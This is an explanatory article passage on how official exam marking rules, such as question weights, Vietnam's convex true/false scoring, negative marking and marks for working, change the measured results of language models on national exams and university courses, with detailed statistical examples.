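The largest test of models against official pass marks is *KokushiMD-10* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which covers ten healthcare professions in Japan, including medicine, dentistry, nursing, pharmacy and midwifery. It includes each profession's national licensing exam for every year from 2020 to 2024, for a total of 50 exams and more than 11,500 questions.

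Pass rules differ by profession, and medicine has some of the strictest. Candidates must score at least 80% on questions designated as essential and also reach the required overall score. Some wrong options are "forbidden" because choosing them would put a patient in serious danger, and a candidate who selects them fails the exam regardless of the total. Accuracy cannot represent this kind of rule because harmless and dangerous mistakes lower it equally.

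Liu and colleagues gave the questions to 33 models as text. Only 12 passed at least one of the 50 exams. GPT-4o, among the best models tested, passed about 70% of the exams, and no model passed consistently across the professions. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would presumably pass many more.

The subject scores are still useful because the leading model varied by profession. GPT-4o had the highest average marks in medicine, dentistry, physical therapy, occupational therapy and optometry, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest in the other five professions. Claude led by 124 marks to 109 in public health nursing, and GPT-4o led by 433 to 414 in medicine. A pooled average would have put one model first for healthcare overall, and which one would have depended mainly on which professions had the longest exams.

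The study counts passes and failures but doesn't separate models that failed on their total score from those that scored below the required 80% on essential questions or picked a forbidden option. For a hospital, the difference between a model that knows too little and one that knows a lot but sometimes recommends something dangerous would matter more than the number of passes.

### Parts of the exam that drop out

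Official weights and pass marks are useful only if the test keeps the parts of the exam they were set for. The tests of Aristo left out diagrams, and AGIEval left out essays. Researchers also commonly drop listening, oral and practical parts, because a text model cannot take them.

If the missing parts carry a share *d* of the marks, and the model gets a proportion *s* of the rest, its result on the whole exam lies between (1 − *d*)*s* and (1 − *d*)*s* + *d*. With 30% of the marks missing and a score of 95% on the remainder, that range is 66.5% to 96.5%. Many studies report the score on the remainder as if the model would have done equally well on the part it didn't take. Sometimes that is a reasonable guess, but the parts researchers drop are often the ones they expect models to do badly on.

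*Pass or Fail?* acknowledges several of these losses in the Greek benchmarks of 2026. Besides Pan-Ex, these include Prot-Ex, which has 1,766 items from the entrance exams of selective state schools. The essay parts of the Greek language exams are missing because the authorities publish no official answers to them. This affects one of the study's main findings, that KriKri-8B can rival much larger models in the humanities. KriKri-8B scored 77.5% on Prot-Ex's open-ended Greek questions, slightly ahead of two models three to four times its size. But these questions involve tasks such as finding a synonym that fits a sentence, and a model can do that well without being able to write a convincing essay.

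Coverage is also uneven among the remaining subjects. Prot-Ex has 750 public items in mathematics and only nine in physics, all open-ended. At a score of around 70%, nine questions give a standard error of up to 15 points, so the physics results are of little use for ranking the models. Religious studies has 90 items, all multiple-choice.

The four models received only text, so the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro describe each image in words and then checked the descriptions by hand. One mathematics question from 2025 shows a stepped pyramid made of cubes. The description gives the dimensions of its four layers, from a single cube at the top to a seven-by-seven square at the bottom. Pupils have to work these out from the drawing, whereas the models were given them. The question therefore tested the models' arithmetic and reasoning but not their ability to read a picture. It is still in the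 benchmark, and a list of the topics covered would not show this change.

Including pictures in a test doesn't guarantee that it measures how well a model reads them, either. About a fifth of the Japanese healthcare questions come with images such as X-rays or clinical photographs. When Liu and colleagues gave the images to the models that accept them, scores hardly changed. GPT-4o's average in medicine rose from 433 to 437, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 414 to 390. Perhaps the written case history was often enough to find the answer, or perhaps the models of the time made poor use of the images. Distinguishing between these explanations would require questions that nobody can answer without the picture.

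### From one paper to a degree

Some researchers have tested models on the courses that make up a degree, not just on a single exam. The best-controlled of these studies is *Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics*, by Walker, Kalaydzhieva and colleagues at University College London (2025). It used all eight written exams from the first year of a British mathematics degree in 2024–25, which contained 33 long questions.

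In March 2025 the researchers sent each question to the version of GPT-4o then used in ChatGPT and kept five answers to each. They copied these by hand into 40 exam scripts, which went to the markers along with the students' scripts. As far as the researchers know, the markers were unaware when they began that some scripts contained AI answers. The model averaged 71.1 out of 100 and the 128 students averaged 69.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Britain, 70 is the usual threshold for first-class honours.

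| Exam | ChatGPT's mean | Students' mean |
|---|---|---|
| Multivariable Calculus | 86.2 | 63.7 |
| Real Analysis | 81.4 | 67.2 |
| Calculus and Probability | 76.8 | 75.4 |
| Applied Mathematics | 74.2 | 69.4 |
| Mechanics and Dynamics | 71.6 | 65.5 |
| Groups and Matrices | 63.6 | 70.6 |
| Logic and Linear Algebra | 61.4 | 74.0 |
| Integration | 53.8 | 66.8 |

The first-class average depends on compensation. ChatGPT's mean was above 70 in five exams and below it in three, so under a rule that demanded 70 in every exam it would have missed a first. A researcher who had tested only Integration would have reported a mediocre student, and one who had tested only Multivariable Calculus an outstanding one. (In Vietnam, too, a model's standing among human candidates varies widely from subject to subject.)

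A programming question, which the model answered almost perfectly every time, partly explains its highest mark, in calculus. Its lowest mark, in Integration, came partly from using theorems that students normally meet in their third year. The theorems were correct, but the exam expected candidates to manage without them. Nobody had told the model what the course covered, and Walker and colleagues suggest that lecture notes might have helped. The low mark therefore reflected ignorance of the syllabus more than of integration. A pool of questions not tied to a course would probably not have revealed this.

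The model appeared far more consistent than the students, with a standard deviation of 1.5 marks in the overall average against 15.1, but its figure depends on how the researchers simulated its exam scripts. The model never sat a whole exam, so they combined its separate answers in every possible way and treated all the answers as independent. Averaging independent results reduces their variation, so the model's standard deviations of 3.1 to 6.5 in the eight single exams automatically give 1.5 for the overall average.

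The students' results didn't even out in this way, because someone who does badly in one exam tends to do badly in the others. If their eight marks had been unrelated, the standard deviation of their averages would have been about 6. Walker and colleagues attribute most of the difference between the students' spread and the model's to the independence of the model's marks. The students' figure also measures variation among 128 people, while the model's measures variation across repeated attempts by a single candidate. A fair test of consistency would compare the model with one student who took the same exams several times.

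The study covers only the written exams from one year of a degree. An older study, now of historical interest, covered more courses in less depth. *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (Borges, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 5,579 questions from exams, assignments and exercises in 50 courses at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The team tried eight ways of prompting the model for each question and took the most frequent answer. GPT-4 answered 65.8% of the questions correctly.

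That pooled figure doesn't tell a university how many of its courses the model would pass. Borges and colleagues therefore grouped the questions by course and by degree programme, and counted the courses in which GPT-4 scored above a given threshold. Four of the nine programmes show how much depends on the threshold:

| Programme | Courses passed at 50% | At 60% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering, first year | 80.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
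| Physics, Bachelor's | 100.0% | 55.6% | 33.3% |
| Computer science, Master's | 100.0% | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| Physics, online | 100.0% | 63.6% | 27.3% |

With a pass mark of 50%, GPT-4 passed every tested physics course in the Bachelor's programme but failed a fifth of the tested first-year engineering courses. With a pass mark of 60% or higher, it did better in engineering than in physics, evidently because many of its physics marks were just above 50%.

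Even 100% in this table doesn't amount to a degree, because the tested courses made up between a third and two thirds of those each programme requires, and the study left out projects, which are a large part of engineering students' work. For the main results, GPT-4 marked the open questions, and it was slightly more generous than human markers on a sample that both marked.

Borges and colleagues also report that GPT-4 answered 85.1% of the questions correctly with at least one of the eight prompts. They present this figure as what a student might achieve if they could recognise a right answer but not produce one. Someone else has to pick out the correct attempt, so the figure isn't the model's own score. If tries are independent and each has a chance *p* of being right, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. Blind guessing on a four-option question succeeds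 25% of the time in one try and 90% of the time in eight.

The main result of a more famous paper, published a year earlier, also involved this kind of selection. In *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models*, Zhang, Florin and colleagues (2023) collected 4,550 questions from the problem sets and exams of the courses required for MIT degrees in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. They reported that GPT-4, with suitable prompting, solved all of a test set of 288 questions without images. News of a perfect score on the MIT curriculum spread quickly on social media.

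Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, examined the published data and code and found that the score meant very little. Wccftech (2023), a technology news site, lists the main faults:

- Ten of the questions could not be solved as they stood. A perfect score was therefore impossible for an honest candidate.
- The prompts included worked examples, and some of these gave away the solution to the question being asked.
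- The program used the recorded correct answer to decide when to stop and when to try another kind of prompt.

GPT-4 also graded the answers, so it kept trying, sometimes with the solution in its prompt, until it judged that its own answer matched the key.

The students began to repeat the simplest part of the experiment, in which GPT-4 answered each question once without being shown examples. By the time of their update, they and volunteer experts had marked 96 answers, about a third of the set. Around 58% were correct, 32% were wrong, and the rest were either mostly correct or invalid. This result is provisional and covers only plain prompting, so it doesn't show how well GPT-4 would have done with better prompts and honest marking.

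Iddo Drori, one of the paper's senior authors, withdrew it nine days after posting it, with a note that the team had not received permission to release the data. In a statement quoted by Wccftech, three MIT professors who co-authored the paper said that he had posted it without the consent of many co-authors and that GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree.

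## How much do official marking rules change a model's result?

Official marking rules can make a model's mark very different from its accuracy, but they change how models rank less often than one might expect. The main exception is a penalty for wrong answers, which can reverse the ranking of two models when one leaves doubtful questions blank and the other guesses.

### Question weights

The simplest rule gives some questions more marks than others. Suppose a paper has 20 questions and 100 marks, and two models each get 16 questions right:

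| Type of question | Marks each | Model A right | Model B right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 short questions | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| 6 medium questions | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 long questions | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| **Accuracy** | | 80% | 80% |
| **Mark out of 100** | | 48 | 84 |

Model B gets almost twice as many marks because it can do the long questions. In general, with *w* for the marks a question carries and *x* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

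share of the marks = accuracy + cov(*w*, *x*) / mean(*w*),

where cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Weights therefore have no effect if a model's mistakes are unrelated to how much the questions are worth. They raise its mark if it does best on the valuable questions and lower it if it does worst on them.

On the Vietnamese exam papers that Nguyen and colleagues used, official marking rules can change one model's result a lot and another's hardly at all. InternVL3.5-8B, a small open model, got 84% of the multiple-choice questions right but only 18% of the short-answer questions. Six short answers carry 3 of the 10 marks in mathematics but only 1.5 in biology, so the same weakness can lose it twice as many marks in mathematics. Claude Opus 5 got 99% of the multiple-choice questions and 95% of the short answers right, so no reasonable set of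 weights would change its result by much.

### Vietnam's convex marking

A program can apply question weights to a list of right and wrong answers because each question is still marked separately. Vietnam's rule for true/false questions requires more information than such a list contains. Since a reform in 2025, exam papers in nearly every subject have included four questions that each ask the candidate to judge four statements. These four questions carry 4 of the 10 marks, although a paper has 22 to 28 questions in total.

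One biology question from 2025 shows how two traits, nail-patella syndrome and ABO blood group, run in a family. Its statements range from a count of the possible combinations of traits to the probability that a couple's first child will have the syndrome and blood group AB. All four statements are true. A candidate who accepts three of them and rejects the fourth gets half a mark, not three quarters:

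| Statements judged correctly | Official mark | Proportional credit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

This is convex marking, because each further correct statement earns more than the one before: 0.10, then 0.15, 0.25 and 0.50. Nguyen and colleagues named their benchmark THPT-Ladder after these steps and the Vietnamese abbreviation for upper secondary school. They define a model's shortfall as the average amount it loses compared with proportional credit. If the model judges *a* statements correctly in a question and the official mark for that is *L*(*a*), then over *Q* questions

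shortfall = (1/*Q*) Σ (0.25*a* − *L*(*a*)).

The shortfall is zero if the model gets every question either completely right or completely wrong. It is largest, at 0.25, if the model gets two or three statements right on every question.

A candidate who flips a coin for each statement has 16 equally likely outcomes per question. One of them has no statement right, four have one right, six have two, four have three, and one has all four. The expected mark is therefore

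(1 × 0 + 4 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.50 + 1 × 1.00) / 16 = 4.90 / 16 = 0.30625.

Proportional credit would give someone who answers by flipping a coin 0.50, so the official rule rewards guessing much less. It still rewards guessing slightly more than an ordinary four-option question, where a blind guess earns a quarter of the marks on average. Over a whole paper, pure guessing earns about 2.7 marks out of 10 in history and 2.0 in mathematics, where guessing earns almost nothing on the short-answer questions.

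### Reliable knowledge or luck?

Nguyen and colleagues argue that convex marking lets an institution withhold marks for knowledge it cannot rely on. One of their own examples is awkward for this view. On the 2026 biology paper, Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, judged 11 of the 16 statements correctly. It got 3, 2, 3 and 3 right in the four questions and earned 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.75 marks. The researchers also submitted a fixed string, the same four answers to every question, without reading the paper. It got 11 statements right too, but in the pattern 2, 4, 1 and 4, which earned 0.25 + 1.00 + 0.10 + 1.00 = 2.35 marks.

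The string was "true, true, false, false". It does better than one might expect because the answer keys are unbalanced. This pattern is the right answer to 14.5% of the questions, compared with 6.25% if all 16 possible patterns were equally common. In mathematics, the first statement was true in every question of every version of the papers. The string earned between 11% and 24% of the marks on a whole paper, and beat the coin-flipper's expected mark on 18 of the 20 papers for which the researchers had keys.

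With 11 of 16 statements right in biology, the official mark can range from 1.75, when the correct answers are spread as evenly as possible, to 2.50. If the 11 correct answers fell at random among the 16 places, Qwen's mark of 1.75 would come up about 35% of the time, and a mark at least as high as the string's 2.35 about 8% of the time. So Qwen's low mark was quite ordinary, but the string was lucky. The example was also selected from only four cases in which a model and the string got the same number of statements right.

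On average, the rule rewards knowledge more than proportional credit does. The gap between a candidate who knows everything and one who flips coins is 0.69 marks per question, compared with 0.50 under proportional credit. But the rule also gives luck more influence over the marks of candidates who know most of the answer. Someone who is sure of three statements and guesses the fourth gets either 0.50 or 1.00, so the guess is worth twice as much as it would be under proportional credit. Good and bad guesses may not cancel out over the four questions of a single paper, as they do over many papers, so a high mark on one paper is weaker evidence of reliable knowledge than Nguyen and colleagues suggest.

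### What the rule did to eight models

The researchers tested three open models and five closed ones in 11 subjects. In this table, the last two columns are averages per true/false question, out of 1.00:

| Model | Share of all marks | Statements right | Official mark | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 97.3% | 0.949 | 0.024 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 96.7% | 0.948 | 0.020 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.8% | 92.6% | 0.884 | 0.042 |
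| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 93.5% | 0.881 | 0.054 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.9% | 92.0% | 0.867 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90.7% | 89.6% | 0.830 | 0.066 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.9% | 84.2% | 0.735 | 0.108 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 69.3% | 75.6% | 0.597 | 0.159 |

All eight models lost marks under the official rule, and the weakest lost eight times as much as GPT-5.5. The rule changed the order of only one pair. Claude Sonnet 5 judged more statements correctly than Qwen3.5-27B but earned slightly fewer marks. The difference was 0.003 marks per question, or about a quarter of a mark over all 84 true/false questions, which is far too small to show that either model is better.

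Nguyen and colleagues conclude that accuracy doesn't predict the shortfall. That is too strong, because in their own results the more accurate models generally lost less. The rank correlation between accuracy and shortfall is about −0.90. They are right that accuracy doesn't determine the shortfall exactly. A model with Sonnet 5's accuracy could average anything from 0.869 to 0.932 marks per question, depending on how its errors were grouped. In practice, though, the models stayed close to what their accuracy implies. If a model judges each statement correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, its expected mark is

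*p*⁴ + 2*p*³(1 − *p*) + 1.5*p*²(1 − *p*)² + 0.4*p*(1 − *p*)³.

For each of the eight models, this formula gives a result within 0.025 of the official mark. The result is always slightly too low, probably because errors tend to cluster in the harder questions.

The effect of the official rules also depends on which scoring method they are compared with. Qwen3.5-27B judged 92.6% of the statements correctly, but it got all four right in only 81.0% of the questions. Its average under the official rules was 0.884, so counting correct statements would overstate its result, and counting only fully correct questions would understate it.

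### From marks to places among the candidates

A small loss of marks can look large when researchers convert it into a rank among human candidates. On the 2025 history paper, the official rule put Qwen3.5-27B ahead of 77% of the 481,293 people who took it. Proportional credit would have put it ahead of 90%. But official scores move in steps of a quarter of a mark, and near the middle of the distribution one step can move a model past several percent of the candidates. One or two misjudged statements could plausibly account for the whole drop.

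The choice of subject made a bigger difference than the marking rule. Qwen3.5-27B got full marks in mathematics in 2025, ahead of 99.95% of about 1.13 million candidates. InternVL3.5-8B ranged from the 18th percentile on its worst paper to the 98th on its best. (Whether such a rank means the same for a machine as for a pupil is a separate question.)

Nguyen and colleagues used percentiles because the exams varied widely in difficulty. A mark of 6 in economics and law was higher than the marks of 8% of candidates in 2025 and 74% in 2026, and the number of candidates with full marks fell from 1,451 to 2. Comparing raw marks across the two years would be badly misleading.

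The papers that were hard for pupils were not reliably hard for models. Of the 18 complete papers, the hardest for pupils was 2025 mathematics, with an average mark of 4.78, compared with 6.52 in history that year. Across the 18 papers, the rank correlation between pupils' average marks and a model's marks was 0.04 for the larger Qwen model, 0.02 for the smaller one and 0.35 for InternVL3.5-8B. For the five closed models, it was between −0.14 and 0.22. The marks of Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.5 had a correlation of 0.86 with each other, so largely the same papers were hard for both.

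With only 18 papers, a correlation of 0.04 is compatible with a true value of nearly 0.5, so the study rules out close agreement between pupils and models but not moderate agreement. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 also got full marks on eight of the papers, so their scores can't be used to tell which of those eight were harder for them.

The testing conditions were also uneven. The researchers ran the open models with their publishers' recommended settings, while most of the closed models accepted only their default settings. Six answers from the open models got no marks because they hit a length limit or were unreadable. The 2025 papers had been public for over a year. The researchers found no clear sign that models did better on them than on the 2026 papers, but they consider this inconclusive.

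### Penalties for wrong answers

Neither weights nor convex marking gives a candidate any reason to leave a question blank. A penalty does. Suppose a right answer earns 1 mark, a wrong answer loses *c* marks and a blank earns 0. A candidate who is right with probability *p* can expect *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) marks from answering, which is more than zero only if

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

India's entrance exam for medical schools, NEET, gives four marks for a right answer and takes away one for a wrong answer. On a scale where a right answer earns 1, the penalty is *c* = 1/4, so answering raises a candidate's expected score whenever their confidence is above 20%. With four options, even a blind guess is right 25% of the time and gains 4 × 0.25 − 1 × 0.75 = 0.25 marks on average. The penalty therefore reduces the gain from guessing but gives a candidate who understands it no reason to leave a question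 blank. A candidate who can rule out one option gains about 0.67 marks on average by guessing among the other three. To make the average gain from blind guessing zero on a question with *n* options, the penalty has to be 1/(*n* − 1) of the marks for a right answer, or one third with four options.

Benchmarks built from such exams do not always keep the penalty. *HinTel-AlignBench* (2025), which tests models in Hindi and Telugu, includes questions from the JEE, India's entrance exam for engineering colleges, but scores them without negative marks. If a question has several correct options, the model gets 1 for selecting all of them, 0.25 for each one if it selects only some, and nothing if it picks a wrong option. The benchmark's own strict rules include giving zero to a correct Hindi answer if the reasoning is in English. The score therefore measures compliance with instructions as well as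 physics or mathematics, and it isn't a mark that a JEE candidate could receive.

If models answer every question, leaving out the penalty for wrong answers doesn't affect their order. With a penalty of *c* marks per wrong answer, a model with accuracy *a* would score *a* − *c*(1 − *a*), which equals (1 + *c*)*a* − *c* and always rises with *a*. The penalty spreads the scores further apart, but it can change their order only if models differ in how often they leave questions blank.

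*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested this on 31 models. The researchers took 1,000 questions from each of three multiple-choice benchmarks and applied six kinds of scoring from educational research, each with its own instructions to the model. For ARC, a set of school science questions, they report how closely the ranking under each rule agreed with the ranking by accuracy:

| Change to the test | Rank correlation with plain accuracy |
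|---|---|
| Penalty of 1/(*n* − 1), with blanks allowed | 0.94 |
| Marks that depend on stated confidence | 0.95 |
| Credit for eliminating wrong options | 0.80 |
| Same scoring, reworded instructions | 0.93 |
| Same scoring, options in a different order | 0.96 |

The penalty changed the ranking no more than rewording the instructions did. The formula predicts this, because most models rarely declined to answer on the easier benchmarks. Some models still moved a long way. On MMLU, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 15th place by accuracy to 24th with the penalty, and Llama 3.1 405B rose from 28th to 19th. But Llama's rise had little to do with good judgement about when to answer, since rewording the original instructions also raised its accuracy, from 69% to 79%.

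Elimination scoring changed the models' order more. Under this rule, a model lists the options it believes are wrong and earns credit for each one, but gets nothing if it eliminates the right answer. This rewards partial knowledge, although the shifts in rank may also reflect how well each model follows unusual instructions. Llama 3.1 70B got 88.5% of the ARC questions right under ordinary marking but only 14.2% of the marks under elimination scoring. *Check The Scoreboard* describes this as reluctance to rule options out. A pupil who knew that many of the answers could eliminate far more of the wrong options.

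When marks depend on stated confidence, candidates don't need to leave questions blank. In the version used, a low-confidence answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong, a medium-confidence answer scores +2 or −2, and a high-confidence answer scores +3 or −6. Medium gives the highest expected mark when the chance of being right is between two thirds and 80%, and high does when it is above 80%. The rule would be good at exposing overconfidence, but like the penalty, it left the ranking almost unchanged.

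### The argument that accuracy rewards guessing

Penalties may matter more for how companies build models than for how a finished set of models ranks, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. The paper uses "hallucination" to mean a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact.

They argue that initial training, in which a model learns to predict text, makes some errors unavoidable even if the training data contain none. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from a pattern, so if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, it should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. Later training could largely fix this by teaching the model to admit ignorance, but developers choose and tune models by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give the same zero for "I don't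 know" as for a wrong answer. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, while the tenth gave a little. They compare these benchmarks with human exams, most of which also reward guessing. Some exams, including NEET, the JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers and told candidates the rule in advance.

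The researchers propose doing the same for models. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than *t* confident, because a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. This reverses the exam rule above by using the confidence threshold to set the penalty. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point, 75% gives 3, and 90% gives 9. They want existing benchmarks to adopt the instruction because separate tests of hallucination get little attention.

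OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's summary of the paper, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. The older model is therefore two points ahead on accuracy. If each right answer earns one mark and each wrong answer loses *c* marks, the scores are 24 − 75*c* and 22 − 26*c*, so the newer model leads when *c* exceeds 2/49, or about 0.04. The mild penalty in NEET would put it about 10 points ahead.

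Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the proposal in a later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, by giving all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models of late 2025. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest accuracy, 37%, compared with 49% for GPT-5 and Grok 4 and 71% for Gemini 3 Pro. Deducting a point for each wrong answer moved Claude up to second place, with 0.07 points per question, ahead of GPT-5 with 0.05 and Grok with 0.02. These figures imply that Claude left about a third of the questions unanswered, and the other models less than a tenth.

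The experiment mainly tested which kind of scoring would encourage developers to reduce hallucinations. The researchers had each model answer twice, compare its answers and decline if they disagreed. Without a stated rule, this lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer judged by accuracy would have a reason not to adopt it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the same basic method improved the score at every penalty. With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers and did not decline.

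The models also declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four still scored below zero without the double-checking, so a program that declined every question would have beaten them. Kalai and colleagues note that they used default settings and did not intend a controlled comparison of the models, which newer ones have since replaced.

### Objections and replies

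The claim about incentives is mathematically hard to dispute. Whether benchmark scoring is a major cause of hallucination is less certain, because that depends on how companies train and select their models. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) supports the argument but limits it in two ways. First, guessing on a multiple-choice question improves a model's expected score even if it has no idea of the answer, but guessing on an open question helps only if it has some idea. Second, a new scoring rule directly changes training only if developers also train on the benchmark, as some do with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Otherwise, the effect depends on whether developers care about the new score.

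Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before answering. A model could therefore learn to follow a stated threshold in tests and still guess freely in ordinary conversation. The threshold also treats all errors as equally bad, although getting a drug dose wrong is worse than getting a date wrong.

The most detailed reply, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), tested whether models can follow such a rule at all. It gave short factual questions to 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of the questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or the words "I abstain" raised this to 91%. The threshold itself had almost no effect. With the extra line in place, raising it from 50% to 90% lowered the share of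 declined questions by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased the share.

A candidate who declines a question when the threshold is 50% should not answer it when the threshold is 90%. Without the extra line, the models did this on 13.5% of the questions on average, and one did so on 40%. When Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was correct, so that they only had to compare it with the threshold, they averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it perfectly.

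Training one of the models to follow thresholds of 50% and 90% didn't fix the problem. It then answered 31% of the questions at the 50% threshold, but only 17% at an easier threshold of 30%. At 75% it answered about 1%, but more than 90% when Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words. The trained behaviour evidently depended on the wording of the prompt.

Letting a simple program decide which questions to answer worked somewhat better than leaving the decision to the model. Moon had each model rate its own answers, adjusted the ratings using questions with known answers, and had the program decline any question whose adjusted rating fell below the threshold. Raising the threshold therefore never makes the program answer more questions. At a threshold of 50%, this method clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction, but at higher thresholds it made little difference. When Moon worked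 out the adjustment on one set of questions and applied it to another, the method sometimes did worse than declining everything.

These results come from small models. The leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold, but larger models don't always respond in proportion to it. Moon cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions even when the instructions set a threshold of only 10%. *I-CALM* (2026) also states rewards in the prompt without retraining the model. According to Moon, it found that the reward for declining mattered much more than the penalty for being wrong. A study that applies an exam's penalty should therefore report whether the prompt stated the rule and how often the model declined.

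### A current benchmark with a penalty

At least one widely used benchmark now penalises errors. AA-Omniscience, which the testing company Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, asks difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and engineering. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced it, gives the same reason as Kalai and colleagues for penalising a wrong guess more than declining to answer. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported at the launch that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly, which would give them a score below zero.

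Scores have risen a good deal since then. The October 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads on it with a net score of 54, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 has 46. By accuracy alone, Fable 5.1 comes first with 68%.

Fable 5.1, one of the two leaders, got 68% of the questions right and had a net score of 46, so it must have got about 22% wrong. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the other leader, Artificial Analysis reports that wrong answers made up 11% of the questions it didn't get right. Together with its net score, this implies that it got about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong, and gave no full answer to the other 37% or so.

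Which model scores higher depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With these percentages, Gemini leads if the penalty is more than about 0.54 points, and Fable leads if it is less. AA-Omniscience deducts a full point, which puts Gemini ahead by 8 points. The same answers would put Fable ahead by about 5 points under NEET's rule, which gives four marks for a right answer and deducts one for a wrong answer.

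## What changes when working and written answers are marked?

Marking the working can separate models that get the same number of answers right, and it is the only way to score a proof or an essay. How many marks a model loses depends heavily on the penalty for each error and on who looks for the errors. The marker is increasingly another AI system. Some of these systems agree with examiners about pupils' work as closely as examiners agree with each other, but this doesn't show that they can mark answers written by AI.

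### What a final-answer check misses

One question in LiveK12Bench, the set of Chinese school questions described earlier, is about a flowerbed shaped like a slice of a ring. The outer arc has twice the radius of the inner one, and the perimeter is fixed at 2*L*. In Part 1, the slice has an angle of 2 radians, and the task is to find how far the middle of the outer arc is from the straight line joining its ends. In Part 2, the task is to find the angle that gives the largest area.

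In part 1 of the solution that Wang and colleagues print, GPT-5 set *L* to 1 without giving a reason and answered ½(1 − cos 1). The correct answer is (*L*/2)(1 − cos 1), but the printed key also leaves out the *L*, so a program that compares final answers would mark GPT-5 right. An examiner might deduct a mark for the assumption. In part 2, GPT-5 derived a correct formula for the area but reached its response limit with only the maximum left to find. The program would give no marks for this, whereas an examiner would normally credit the derivation.

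Exam boards include such credit in the marking scheme as process marks. Fox, Samra and Jung (2026), in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, give a GCSE-style example in which pupils find the highest common factor of 84 and 126. Pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take GCSE exams at about 16. A correct method, such as breaking either number into primes, earns one mark, and the answer, 42, earns another. A pupil who factorises correctly but then makes a mistake still gets half the marks.

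Some markers are stricter about right answers with bad working. Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, gave no marks when a model forced faulty steps to give the correct value. In one electromagnetism question, models lost marks for not stating that light is an electromagnetic wave. The researchers attributed this to a peculiarity of the marking scheme rather than ignorance of physics. Marks for working can therefore depend on a candidate knowing what an examiner expects to be written down.

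Proofs and essays can't be marked by checking a final answer. A proof question usually states the conclusion, so all the marks are for the argument. A proof that omits a difficult case may still look complete. Essays can't be marked by matching them to a model answer, because two good essays on the same title may not have a sentence in common.

### How LiveK12Bench marks the working

Wang and colleagues collected 2,114 questions from 200 Chinese high-school papers published in 2026: 772 in mathematics, 532 in chemistry, 414 in biology and 396 in physics. Teachers supplied the reference answers and worked solutions. About 70% of the questions are multiple choice, and in a real exam the working for these would not normally be marked.

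The researchers tested 12 models released between late 2024 and February 2026. Newer models have since replaced all of them. Questions come as text alone, text with cropped pictures, or images of whole exam pages.

A panel of AI judges compares each solution with the reference and looks for three kinds of error: misreading the information in the question, adding an unsupported assumption, and drawing a conclusion that doesn't follow. If a question is worth *V* marks and the judges find *e* of the three kinds, the process mark is

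*P* = *V* − 3*e*.

The outcome mark, *O*, divides the question's marks equally among its parts and counts the parts with a correct final answer. The two then combine into the exam score for the question:

exam score = ½ × *P* × (*O*/*V*) + ½ × *O*.

Suppose the flowerbed question is worth 12 marks and the judges object to the assumption about *L*. GPT-5 gets one of two parts right, so *O* = 6 and *P* = 12 − 3 = 9. Its exam score is ½ × 9 × ½ + ½ × 6 = 5.25 out of 12.

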